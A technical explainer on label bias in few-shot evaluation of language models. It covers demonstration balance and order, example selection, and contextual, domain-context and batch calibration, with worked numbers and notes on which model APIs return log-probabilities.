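If an evaluator draws four demonstrations at random, without balancing, from a large pool with equal numbers of Positive and Negative examples, the 16 possible label sequences are equally likely. Only six are balanced (3 in 8), while eight have a 3–1 split (1 in 2) and two contain only one class (1 in 8).

With eight demonstrations there are 256 sequences:

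| Split | Sequences | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 70 | 27.3% |
| 5–3 | 112 | 43.8% |
| 6–2 | 56 | 21.9% |
| 7–1 | 16 | 6.3% |
| 8–0 | 2 | 0.8% |

Longer prompts are therefore less often exactly balanced, but also less often extremely lopsided. The chance that one class has at most one demonstration is 62.5% with four shots and 7% with eight.

A skewed pool greatly changes these odds. In TweetEval, a dataset of tweets labeled by emotion, 8.7% of the test tweets express optimism. If the pool has the same mix, a random four-shot prompt has a 69% chance (0.913⁴) of including no optimistic tweet. The chance is 48% for eight shots and 34% for twelve.

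### How much balance matters

Reif and Schwartz tested imbalance on 197 two-class tasks with eight demonstrations. For each task they built ten prompts, two for each split in the table above. In the uneven pairs, one prompt favoured the first label and the other the second. They ran the prompts on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Mistral 7B, with and without instruction tuning. Macro-F1 and both bias measures barely changed between the 4–4 and 6–2 splits. These scores became clearly worse only when a class had one demonstration or none, and even then the instruction-tuned models were less affected.

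This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a strong majority label bias in GPT-3, but much of the difference may come from the number of shots. They used four demonstrations, so any imbalance left a class with one demonstration or none. Their prompts were all either balanced or in the range where Reif and Schwartz also saw harm.

The models and tasks differed too. Zhao and colleagues measured the bias on one dataset with a smaller model and a prompt without instructions. Reif and Schwartz described the task in their prompts, which can make up for a missing demonstration. They also averaged their results over many tasks, so a few badly affected tasks would hardly show. Their models were already strongly biased with balanced prompts, so imbalance may have had less room to increase the bias.

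Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Logit Separability-Driven Samples and Multiple Class-Related Words Selection*, used a scoring method to choose one demonstration per class, then unbalanced the prompts by removing one class's only demonstration. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 82.9% to 79.5% for LLaMA2-7b and from 66.7% to 53.8% for the older and smaller GPT2-xl. On SST-2, GPT2-xl dropped from 85.2% to 51.0%, about chance, while LLaMA2-7b lost only 3.4 points.

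GPT2-xl did better without the demonstration on two of the seven datasets, by 8.8 points on product reviews and 6.0 on descriptions of emotions. Removing an example both unbalances the prompt and shortens it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Zhu and colleagues also used one chosen set of examples per dataset and model, so some of these differences may come from the particular examples.

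### Why the rarer class suffers

He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason for the harm. They consider an idealised model trained on prompts in which the mix of two classes varied. Such a model learns to estimate the mix for each new task from the demonstrations. If the prompt has n₊ positive and n₋ negative demonstrations, then for a test input x

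P(Positive | x) = (n₊ + 1) × N(x) / [ (n₊ + 1) × N(x) + (n₋ + 1) ]

N(x) is how many times better x fits the positive class than the negative one. For a review that fits Negative three times better, N(x) = 1/3, and a balanced 4–4 prompt gives Positive a probability of 25%. With six positive and two negative demonstrations, the probability rises to 44%, and the model still answers correctly. With a 7–1 split, it rises to 57%, and the answer flips to Positive. For a review that fits Negative only twice as well, the answer flips at 6–2.

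This example holds N(x) fixed, but in the full theory N(x) also depends on the demonstrations, because the model uses them to estimate what each class looks like. He and colleagues prove that accuracy on a class approaches zero as the class's share of the demonstrations approaches zero. The proof concerns very long prompts, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size at eight shots. They also tested Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B on SST-2 with 50 demonstrations. As the share of positive demonstrations rose, both models classified more positive reviews correctly and fewer negative ones.

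### Balanced or natural proportions

In this theory, preferring the more common class isn't a mistake in itself. If 90% of real inputs are positive, a model that infers this from the prompt will be right more often. Balanced demonstrations suggest that the classes are equally common, which is wrong for most real data.

Suppose 10% of transactions are fraudulent, and one transaction fits the fraud class twice as well as the honest class. After a balanced prompt, the idealised model gives fraud a probability of 67%. The true probability is 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or 18%. If the model answers "fraud" in such cases, it will be wrong about four times in five, but it will catch fraud it would otherwise miss. He and colleagues recommend balance for tasks like fraud detection, where missing the rare class does more harm than a false alarm. Natural proportions make more sense if the goal is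 the highest overall accuracy.

However, short prompts can't reproduce natural proportions well. In eight demonstrations, a class that makes up 8.7% of the data should appear 0.7 times, so it is either missing or overrepresented. Szczęsny and colleagues compared natural and balanced sampling on TweetEval, using the same number of demonstrations for each, ten seeds and three instruction-tuned models. The table gives the F1 score for the optimism class, with the balanced examples in random order.

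| Model | Natural sampling | Balanced sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | +0.050 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | +0.058 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | +0.009 |

Szczęsny and colleagues summarise the gain as about five percentage points. That fits the two smaller models but not the 70-billion-parameter one, whose gain is under one point. They don't report the spread over the ten seeds, and the test set has only 123 optimistic tweets, so the smallest gain could easily be noise.

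### Can balance make things worse?

Li and colleagues conclude that distributing option labels uniformly across the demonstrations may worsen answer-position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. If this is right, evaluators using multiple-choice tests should be cautious about balancing the letters of the correct answers.

Their experiments don't support the claim because none compared evenly distributed answer letters with uneven ones. The relevant comparison was between prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with the same five examples, taken from an earlier project called FLAN. Five correct answers can't be spread evenly over four letters, so the letters in these demonstrations were uneven. With these examples, the gap between answer positions grew in three of the six models under a trillion parameters and shrank in the other three.

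The result is therefore better evidence that a fixed set of demonstrations can increase position bias in some models. It may even support the opposite conclusion, if the increase came from correct answers being spread unevenly over the letters. A proper test would use the same four or eight questions as demonstrations in two versions, reordering the options so that the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters in one version and concentrated on one letter in the other.

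### Order still matters in a balanced prompt

Two prompts with the same balanced examples can still push a model towards different labels. Guo and Yuan, whose work on label collapse used balanced prompts, compared four arrangements. With eight demonstrations, where P is the first label word of a pair and N the second, they were:

- alternating: P N P N P N P N
- grouped: P P P P N N N N
- blocked: P P P N N N P N
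- shuffled: P N N N P N P P

The next table shows how often a model answered with the first label word in some of these conditions. A good classifier would do so about 50% of the time.

| Model and label pair | Alternating | Grouped | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLLaDA, clean/toxic | 43% | 1% | 20% |
| LLaDA-Instruct, cat/dog | 82% | 17% | 47% |
| LLaDA-Base, safe/unsafe | 35% | 2% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5, safe/unsafe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

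For LLaDA-Instruct, grouping the examples reversed the preferred label from "cat" to "dog". With "ancient" and "modern" as label words, all five models answered "modern" to most queries when the examples were grouped, although three had almost always answered "ancient" when the examples alternated. Grouped prompts end with a run of N labels, so recency bias could explain these shifts, but it doesn't explain why Llama-3 still answered "cat" 89% of the time after four "dog" examples in a row. Guo and Yuan always put the P examples first in their grouped prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether the grouping or the final class caused the shifts.

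No arrangement was best at avoiding one-sided answers in every model. Averaged over label pairs and prompt lengths, the grouped order produced more one-sided answers than the alternating order in LLaDA-Base, iLLaDA and Qwen3.5, but fewer in Llama-3 and LLaDA-Instruct. Guo and Yuan tested shuffled prompts in fewer conditions, so there is less evidence on how they compare. One shuffled prompt gave 18% for iLLaDA on clean/toxic, far worse than the alternating prompt.

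With some label words, the bias persisted regardless of balance or order. All five models kept answering "circle" rather than "square" in every arrangement, and up to 30 demonstrations did not reliably fix this in any of them. Guo and Yuan suggest comparing arrangements to diagnose the bias. If the answers change a lot between arrangements, the bias probably comes from how the model processes the demonstrations. If they stay the same, the label words are the likelier cause, and the evaluator should try different ones.

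Szczęsny and colleagues also compared different orders of the same examples and found mostly small differences. They recommend alternating the classes and starting each round with the most common one. Averaged over four datasets, this beat a random order by 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. The advantage was not consistent across datasets, and one of the four has equally common classes, so it has no most common class to start with. For the rare optimism class, grouping the examples by class and putting the optimistic tweets last worked better, as recency bias would suggest.

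A random shuffle is the safer default for an evaluation. A fixed pattern puts the same order effect into every run, so more seeds can't average it out. With a new shuffle for each seed, at least part of the effect shows up in the spread of scores across seeds. Using separate seeds for choosing and ordering the examples also lets the evaluator change one while keeping the other fixed.

### Random examples or similar ones

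An evaluator can search the pool for examples similar to each test input instead of drawing them at random. A program turns every text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the examples whose numbers are closest to those of the input. The evaluator can balance the classes by taking the closest examples from each one.

Zhu and colleagues ran both methods with one example per class. For the random version, they drew new examples for each test input and averaged the accuracy over five seeds.

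| Model | Method | TREC | ISEAR (emotions) | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | Random | 68.2% | 70.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Similar | 77.8% | 64.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT2-xl | Random | 46.8% | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT2-xl | Similar | 56.2% | 44.1% | 55.1% |

Similar examples raised both models' scores by more than nine points on TREC, perhaps because questions with similar wording often have the same type of answer. On ISEAR they helped GPT2-xl but hurt LLaMA2-7b. The averages were close, so neither method is clearly better. In work on software requirements, Alturayeif and colleagues found a third method particularly effective, which is to choose examples that differ from one another while taking their labels into account.

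The choice also changes what the score measures. The mean over random balanced sets estimates how well the model does with a typical balanced prompt. With similar examples, the score measures the model, the search program and this particular pool together. That is the right thing to measure if users will run the same system, but it is less informative about the model alone.

Similarity search picks the same examples for an input every time, so the standard deviation over seeds is zero. The score still depends on the pool, because a different pool would contain different neighbours. The evaluator can measure this variation by repeating the test with a random half of the pool each time. With random sampling, the standard deviation over seeds already includes more of this variation, especially when each run uses one set of examples for the whole test.

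If the search for similar examples has no rule for balance, most of the examples may come from one class, often the correct one, because similar texts often have the same label. A model that only repeats the majority label could then score well, but its score would mostly reflect the search. Bias checks also take more runs with any kind of search, because each test input has its own prompt. For a test of 1,000 inputs, checking with a content-free input such as "N/A" takes 1,000 extra runs instead of one.

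## Applying contextual calibration

Balanced demonstrations remove one cause of label bias, but others remain, such as the order of the examples and the model's preference for certain label words. Contextual calibration uses the model's response to a content-free input to correct for all of them at once, without identifying which one produced the bias.

### The procedure

Zhao and colleagues correct one finished prompt at a time:

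1. Settle the format, the label words, the demonstrations and their order, and keep them fixed.
2. Put "N/A" where the test input would go. Read off the probability of each label word and divide each by their sum.
3. Repeat step 2 with two other placeholders, the word "MASK" in square brackets and an empty string. For each label, average the three probabilities.
4. Put a real test input into the same prompt, read off the label probabilities in the same way, and divide each by that label's average from step 3.
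5. Predict the label with the largest result.

Steps 2 and 3 happen once per prompt, and steps 4 and 5 once per test input. The method uses no labelled data beyond the demonstrations.

In the two-shot film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 0.618 for "N/A". The other inputs in this table are invented:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| "MASK" in brackets | 0.600 | 0.400 |
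| Empty string | 0.636 | 0.364 |
| Average of the three | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| A real review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The review after division | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| The same, divided by their sum | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Without the correction, the model labels the review Positive. The correction changes the answer to Negative because the model gives Positive a probability of 58% for this review, which is less than it gives Positive when there is no review.

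With two labels, the correction only moves the decision threshold. If p is the probability of Positive, the corrected answer is Positive when

p / 0.618 > (1 − p) / 0.382

which simplifies to p > 0.618. The threshold moves from 0.5 to whatever probability the content-free input received. The reviews stay in the same order from most to least positive, so the method can't help if the model doesn't separate good reviews from bad ones. It can help a prompt like the one described earlier, where the best threshold was 0.68, but it finds that threshold only if the content-free inputs happen to score close to 0.68.

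### The formula and its additive variant

Zhao and colleagues write the correction as

q = softmax(W p + b)

Here p is the list of label probabilities, W is a table of weights, b is a list of numbers to add, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. This form comes from confidence calibration, where developers fit the weights to labelled data. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes the simplest such method, temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by a single number. Developers choose the number that makes the correct labels in a validation set as probable as possible.

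An evaluator with four or eight labelled examples can't fit weights reliably, so contextual calibration sets them from the content-free probabilities, p_cf:

W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹, b = 0

"Diag" means that W has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, so each label gets its own weight. In the example, the weights are 1/0.618 = 1.62 for Positive and 1/0.382 = 2.62 for Negative.

The softmax never changes which label has the highest score, but it changes the scores. For a review with a Positive probability of 0.95, dividing by the sum, as in the table, gives 0.92, while softmax gives 0.80. Neither is a good measure of confidence, because the procedure doesn't compare the scores with how often the model is right.

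In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues describe another way to make the labels equal for a content-free input, which is to subtract:

W = identity, b = −p_cf

Each label's score is then its probability minus its content-free probability. In the example, Positive gets 0.58 − 0.618 = −0.038 and Negative gets 0.038, so the answer is again Negative. With two labels, both versions always give the same answer because they set the threshold at the content-free probability.

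With three or more labels, dividing by the content-free probabilities and subtracting them can lead to different predictions. Suppose the content-free probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a test input gets 0.66, 0.20 and 0.14. Division gives 1.10, 0.67 and 1.40, so it predicts the third label. Subtraction gives +0.06, −0.10 and +0.04, so it predicts the first. Division favours labels with low content-free probabilities, because a small absolute increase in a low probability is a large relative increase.

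Zhao and colleagues found that dividing by the content-free probabilities worked better for classification, while subtracting them worked better for tasks where the model writes its answer freely. Division probably did worse on free text because the correction there covers all of GPT-3's roughly 50,000 tokens. Most of these have tiny content-free probabilities, and dividing by a tiny number can give an irrelevant token the highest score. For free-text tasks, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of each answer, since the rest usually followed almost automatically.

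### Why division works

Bayes' rule splits a label's probability into two parts. If C is the prompt without the test input, x the test input and y a label, then

P(y | x, C) = P(y | C) × P(x | y, C) / P(x | C)

P(y | C) is the *prior*, the probability of the label before the model sees the input. P(x | y, C) is how well the input fits the label. P(x | C) is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest. Dividing P(y | x, C) by the prior therefore ranks the labels by fit alone. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) describes contextual calibration this way, with the content-free input used to estimate the prior.

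With seven positive demonstrations and one negative, the idealised model of He and colleagues gave Positive a probability of 57% for a review that fits Negative three times better. A content-free input fits both classes equally well, so only the counts matter, and Positive gets (7 + 1) / (7 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 80%. Dividing 57% by 80% and 43% by 20%, then rescaling, gives 25% for Positive, the same answer the model gives after a balanced prompt. Calibration may not correct real models this exactly.

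Dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms. In the earlier example, the separation of the review is log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32, that of the content-free input is log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48, and the corrected separation is −0.16. Many programs return log-probabilities, and an evaluator who divides the review's log-probabilities by those of the content-free input gets 1.13 for Positive and 0.90 for Negative, and so wrongly chooses Positive. The correct method is to subtract the log-probabilities, or to convert them to probabilities before dividing.

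### What the method assumes

The correction assumes that the model's bias on a content-free input matches its bias on real inputs. If the bias is stronger on "N/A" than on real reviews, the threshold moves too far and creates errors in the opposite direction. Domain-label bias breaks this assumption because a generic placeholder doesn't reveal it. The assumption also fails on tasks that compare two sentences, because two copies of "N/A" look like a match. Long labels can cause problems too.

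The method also assumes that the classes are about equally common. It makes every label equally probable when the input is empty, which is the wrong starting point if 70% of the test reviews are positive. An evaluator who knows the true proportions can multiply each corrected score by its class's share of the test set before picking the largest. This has no effect if the classes are balanced. For the example review, the scores become 0.94 × 0.7 = 0.66 for Positive and 1.10 × 0.3 = 0.33 for Negative, so the prediction changes back to Positive. The threshold falls from 0.618 to 0.41.

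Whether to use it depends on the metric. Equal class shares suit macro-F1 better than plain accuracy, for the same reason that balanced demonstrations do. The evaluator should not take class proportions from the test labels, because that would leak the test answers into the method.

### Earlier and parallel corrections

Dividing by a prior is older than contextual calibration. Brown and colleagues did it in their bare-cue correction for GPT-3, and dialogue researchers had used a similar ratio, *pointwise mutual information*, to steer programs away from replies that would fit any conversation.

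Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, arrived at a close relative of contextual calibration from a different problem. Their example is a multiple-choice question about what to use for submerging oneself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible wording, and "Bathtub", which is not on the list, takes much of what the right idea deserves. A rare phrase can therefore lose to a wrong but common one such as "Puddle". Their score, *domain-conditional PMI*, is

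score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | short cue)

For a question such as "The bar closed because", the cue is just "because". Holtzman and colleagues first tried using the probability of the answer without any context, but those estimates varied widely because GPT-2 and GPT-3 never learned to assign probabilities to isolated fragments of text.

Both methods divide a label's probability by the probability the model gives it without a real question. Contextual calibration keeps the rest of the prompt, including the demonstrations, so its denominator reflects majority label bias and recency bias as well as the model's preference for common words. The other method keeps only a bare cue, so its denominator reflects mainly that preference, which accounts for most of the bias in a zero-shot prompt but not in a few-shot one.

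Holtzman and colleagues report that their scoring method beats contextual calibration in most cases. They took the calibrated zero-shot scores from Zhao and colleagues instead of rerunning the method, and the two papers' uncorrected scores differ, sometimes by a lot. The table therefore shows each method's result next to the uncorrected score from the same paper. In RTE and CB, the model decides whether one text follows from another, with two possible answers in RTE and three in CB.

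| Dataset and GPT-3 size | Uncorrected → contextual calibration | Uncorrected → domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, 2.7B | 44.8 → 49.5 | 48.7 → 51.6 |
| RTE, 175B | 57.8 → 57.8 | 56.0 → 64.3 |
| CB, 2.7B | 44.6 → 50.0 | 51.8 → 57.1 |
| CB, 175B | 30.4 → 48.2 | 48.2 → 50.0 |
| SST-2, 2.7B | 57.2 → 71.4 | 53.7 → 72.3 |
| SST-2, 175B | 71.6 → 75.8 | 63.6 → 71.4 |

Domain-conditional PMI has the higher final score in five of the six rows. But each method has the larger gain in three rows, and the average gain is about 7.5 points for both. The results on these three datasets don't show that either correction is better.

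The results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, show what happens when the classes are uneven. From the cue alone, GPT-3 gives the same answer to every question. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, that answer is right 62.2% of the time, so about 62% of the questions share one answer. When that model also read the question, its accuracy fell to 58.5%, and dividing by the prior lowered it further, to 53.5%. The largest model improved slightly with the division, from 62.5% to 64.0%.

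### What the 2021 experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested contextual calibration on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and on GPT-3 models with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. They used six classification datasets, one fact-completion dataset and four tasks that involve extracting a detail from a sentence. For each number of shots, from one to eight, they drew five random sets of demonstrations, in arbitrary order. They scored the same five sets with and without calibration, so the choice of demonstrations can't explain the difference in scores.

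The table shows some of the largest effects first, then cases with little or no gain. All figures are accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over the five sets.

| Dataset | GPT-3 size | Shots | Uncorrected | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 175B | 4 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| TREC | 175B | 1 | 57.7 ± 6.0 | 75.7 ± 1.4 |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 1 | 25.9 ± 4.4 | 61.6 ± 2.9 |
| CB | 175B | 4 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
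| SST-2 | 2.7B | 8 | 54.0 ± 4.3 | 82.0 ± 5.5 |
| CB | 2.7B | 1 | 33.8 ± 16.6 | 33.0 ± 7.3 |
| RTE | 175B | 8 | 66.2 ± 5.8 | 65.5 ± 2.5 |
| SST-2 | 175B | 8 | 95.6 ± 1.0 | 95.3 ± 0.7 |
| ATIS (departure day) | 13B | 1 | 97.9 ± 0.6 | 95.5 ± 4.6 |

Contextual calibration raised mean accuracy in 32 of 36 comparisons, which covered six classification datasets, the 2.7B and 175B models, and three numbers of shots. The four drops were all under one point. Where the model already did well, as on SST-2 at 175B, there was little bias to remove. Zhao and colleagues give the largest gain as 30.0 points, but their DBPedia results include gains of 35.7 and 37.7 points.

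Calibration also prevented much of the accuracy loss caused by adding a single demonstration. On DBPedia, going from zero to one demonstration lowered the uncorrected 2.7B model's accuracy but raised the calibrated model's from 38.7% to 61.6%. On AGNews and TREC, the calibrated model's accuracy still fell, but by 3.6 and 2.0 points, compared with 11.7 and 6.7 without calibration.

Calibration reduces variance less consistently than the abstract suggests. The standard deviation fell in 16 of 18 comparisons for the 175B model, but for the 2.7B model it fell in 8 and rose in 10. Some of these changes are noise, since a standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate. But calibration can also be expected to increase the spread when it corrects collapsed prompts. These score near chance with a small spread, as the uncorrected 54.0 ± 4.3 on SST-2 seems to show, and removing the bias exposes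 differences in how well the example sets teach the task.

Calibration improved GPT-2 XL's accuracy in most few-shot comparisons too, but its worst failure was on zero-shot CB, where it cut the model's accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. It also reduced the model's zero-shot accuracy on DBPedia by 6.0 points.

Zhao and colleagues did not balance the classes in their demonstrations, so contextual calibration could remove majority label bias that balanced sampling would have prevented. An evaluator who already balances the prompt should expect a smaller gain than they reported. The models they tested also date from 2019 and 2020, and on more recent models, Zhou and colleagues and others have found tasks where the method fails or lowers accuracy.

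To see how well a correction of this kind could do, Zhao and colleagues also used a labelled validation set to search for the best possible W, with one weight per label. On AGNews with the 175B model, contextual calibration came close to this "oracle" with weights estimated from the content-free input, without using any of the validation labels. They ran the comparison on only one dataset, and AGNews suits the method well because it has four equally common topics and a single text to classify.

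With demonstrations fixed, the correction also raised the average and worst accuracy across 15 prompt formats for SST-2 and narrowed the spread. Accuracy still varied between formats, and Zhao and colleagues say only that calibration reduces the need to tune prompts.

### Choosing the content-free input

Zhao and colleagues compared nine choices of content-free input, on AGNews with no demonstrations and on SST-2 with one:

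| Content-free input | AGNews | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| "N/A" | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| "MASK" in brackets | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| Empty string | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Average of the three above | 66.5 | 79.0 |
| "the" | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| "abc" | 57.3 | 77.5 |
| "the man." | 62.0 | 79.4 |
| 18 random letters | 64.5 | 79.3 |
| 21 random letters and digits | 65.5 | 78.4 |

Every placeholder string did better than no correction, so the method doesn't depend on one particular string. The choice of string still changed accuracy by about ten points on each dataset, which is more than many published differences between methods. No string was best on both datasets. "Abc" did well on SST-2 but worst of all on AGNews.

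The average of three placeholders beat each of its parts on both datasets. Averaging makes sense because it partly cancels the effects specific to each string. However, Zhao and colleagues picked this combination because it did best on AGNews, then reused it everywhere, so its AGNews score is slightly inflated. SST-2 is the fairer test, and there "the man." and one of the random strings did marginally better than the average.

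Evaluators should choose the placeholders before seeing any test scores and report which ones they used. Trying ten and keeping the one that scores best on the test set would amount to tuning on the test answers. The placeholder can also be adapted to the task. For fact completion, Zhao and colleagues replaced only the subject of the sentence, as in "N/A was born in".

### What the correction costs

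Contextual calibration adds few model runs when all test inputs for a given seed share one prompt. Testing 1,000 inputs over five seeds takes 5,000 ordinary runs, and calibrating with three placeholders adds 15. If every input has its own prompt, calibration adds 15,000 runs.

The content-free probabilities are specific to one exact prompt and one model. If an evaluator computes them for the first seed and reuses them for the rest, they don't correct the bias of the other seeds' prompts.

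The method also needs the probability of every label word, for both the real inputs and the placeholders. Some services return only the most probable tokens at each step. Google's reference page *Generate content with the Gemini API* gives a maximum of 20. A label word can easily miss that list when the input is "N/A", since the model may give more probability to words that point out the missing input. The evaluator then doesn't know the number to divide by, and can't use zero in its place.

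### Which models still return label probabilities

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues could read GPT-3's probabilities through OpenAI's public interface. Several of today's leading commercial models don't offer them.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and can return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page shows that Astra also lacks the older Completions endpoint. That endpoint continued a piece of text, so it suited prompts that end in "Sentiment:".

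Other settings can also prevent a model from returning log-probabilities. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that these two older models returned label log-probabilities with reasoning off, but returned an empty list when the user forced the answer into a fixed structure. Forcing the structure is natural in a classification test, so it's worth checking one response for log-probabilities before starting a long run.

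Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and later withdrew them for newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them on the company's cloud platform in July 2025. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, found that they worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. According to the reply, this was intended, and the 3.X models no longer return them. Google's reference page still lists the settings without naming the models that support them, so the practical way to check Gemini 4 is to send a request and look at the response.

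Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, because the evaluator runs the model and can read the probability of every token. This is one reason most research on label bias uses such models.

### Working without label probabilities

An evaluator can estimate missing probabilities by sampling. If the model answers the same prompt many times, the share of "Positive" answers approaches the probability of Positive. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are, must be 1 so that the model draws answers according to its own probabilities. Anthropic's recent models already run at 1, because they reject lower values and the layer caps higher ones at 1. The layer returns one answer per request, whereas Google's interface can return several and charges for the prompt only once.

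Sampling works well for measuring the bias of a prompt. With 400 answers to "N/A", the standard error of a share near 62% is about 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish it from 50%. Correcting individual predictions takes many more samples. To place the review at 0.58 two standard errors below a threshold of 0.618, the evaluator would need about 675 answers to that one review. Inputs far from the threshold need only a handful, so a program could stop early on those and use more samples for inputs near the threshold. A label that never appears among the sampled answers to "N/A" again leads to division by zero. Adding one to every label's count avoids this but introduces a small distortion.

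When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its final label depends on that reasoning, which varies from run to run. The share of "Positive" answers across samples still describes the model's behaviour, but it mixes the bias of the prompt with the effect of the reasoning. With "N/A" as the input, the model may reason that there is nothing to classify. Zhao and colleagues designed and tested their correction for models that answer directly, so their results don't show whether it helps when a model reasons first.

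If sampling costs too much, the evaluator can still use labelled examples from outside the test set to count predictions per class, and choose label words and an arrangement of demonstrations that reduce the bias. The score then describes the model with that prompt, and the evaluator reports it as uncalibrated.

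## Estimating the bias from realistic inputs

How well contextual calibration works depends on its content-free input, and on some tasks "N/A" has a meaning of its own. For example, QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the label is "entailment" if the sentence answers the question and "not entailment" if it doesn't. With placeholders, the test input becomes "Question: N/A, Sentence: N/A". Zhou and colleagues found that this input biases the model towards "entailment", probably because two identical strings look like a match.

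Suppose the placeholder pair gets a probability of 0.90 for "entailment" (an invented number). The correction then moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90, so a real pair that scores 0.80 becomes "not entailment". With one demonstration per class, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above guessing. It raised the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L from 64.7% to 69.7%.

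Part of the loss may come from how Zhou and colleagues applied the correction. When the model favours "entailment" on the placeholder, the correction should push predictions towards "not entailment", yet they report that the corrected predictions lean towards "entailment". They also describe the correction as rotating the decision boundary in a plot of the model's log scores. Both would follow if their code divided log-probabilities instead of probabilities, in which case their scores for contextual calibration would be too low.

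Contextual calibration also lowered accuracy on QNLI in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which tested two Qwen2.5 models with three demonstrations. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 74.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On MNLI, which also compares two texts, the same correction raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.0% to 79.8%. Placeholders can therefore work on sentence pairs, but not reliably.

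Most of the alternatives still remove an estimate of the model's prior preference for each label, but they compute that estimate from inputs that look more like the real ones.

### Random words from the task

*Domain-context calibration*, the method of Fei and colleagues, replaces "N/A" with random words from the dataset. The evaluator collects the words of the unlabelled test texts, draws as many as an average text contains, and puts them where the test input would go. Repeating this 20 times and averaging gives the estimate:

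P̄(y) = (1/20) × Σ P(y | random text j, C)

score(y) = P(y | x, C) / P̄(y)

C is again the prompt without the test input. The random texts use the task's vocabulary but have almost no meaning, so the estimate includes domain-label bias. The method adds 20 model runs per prompt. In tests on four datasets, drawing the words from 50 unlabelled texts was enough.

Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on 24 datasets with eight demonstrations and five seeds. On tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral", macro-F1 was 32.8 without correction, 36.4 with contextual calibration and 61.2 with domain-context calibration. The 20% average improvement they report for domain-context calibration is relative. Mean macro-F1 over the 24 datasets rose about ten points, from 48.9 without correction to 59.1, while contextual calibration reached only 50.1.

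The correction also changed which label words worked best. Without it, GPT-J did better on the hate dataset with "favor" and "against", or even with "X" and "Y", than with "neutral" and "hate", but "neutral" and "hate" did best once the correction was applied. An evaluator who chooses label words by their uncorrected scores may therefore reject the best pair.

Random words work badly when the task is about the relation between two texts. On QNLI, domain-context calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model picks up accidental links between the random words and the demonstrations. A simpler explanation is that a random sentence doesn't answer a random question, so a model that prefers "not entailment" for such a pair is choosing the correct label rather than showing bias.

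### A batch of test inputs

*Batch calibration* uses the real test inputs. Zhou and colleagues average each label's log-probability over a batch of M unlabelled inputs and subtract the average:

b(y) = (1/M) × Σ log P(y | xᵢ, C)

score(y) = log P(y | x, C) − b(y)

The evaluator needs these log-probabilities for the ordinary predictions anyway, so the correction adds no model runs. Take four invented reviews, the first two positive and the last two negative:

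| Review | P(Positive) | log P(Positive) | log P(Negative) | Positive, corrected | Negative, corrected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.23 | −0.86 | Positive |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.12 | −0.17 | Positive |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.43 | −1.05 | −0.09 | 0.39 | Negative |
| 4 | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.26 | 0.64 | Negative |
| Average | | −0.34 | −1.44 | | | |

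Without the correction, the model classifies all four reviews as positive. Subtracting the averages moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 and makes all four predictions correct.

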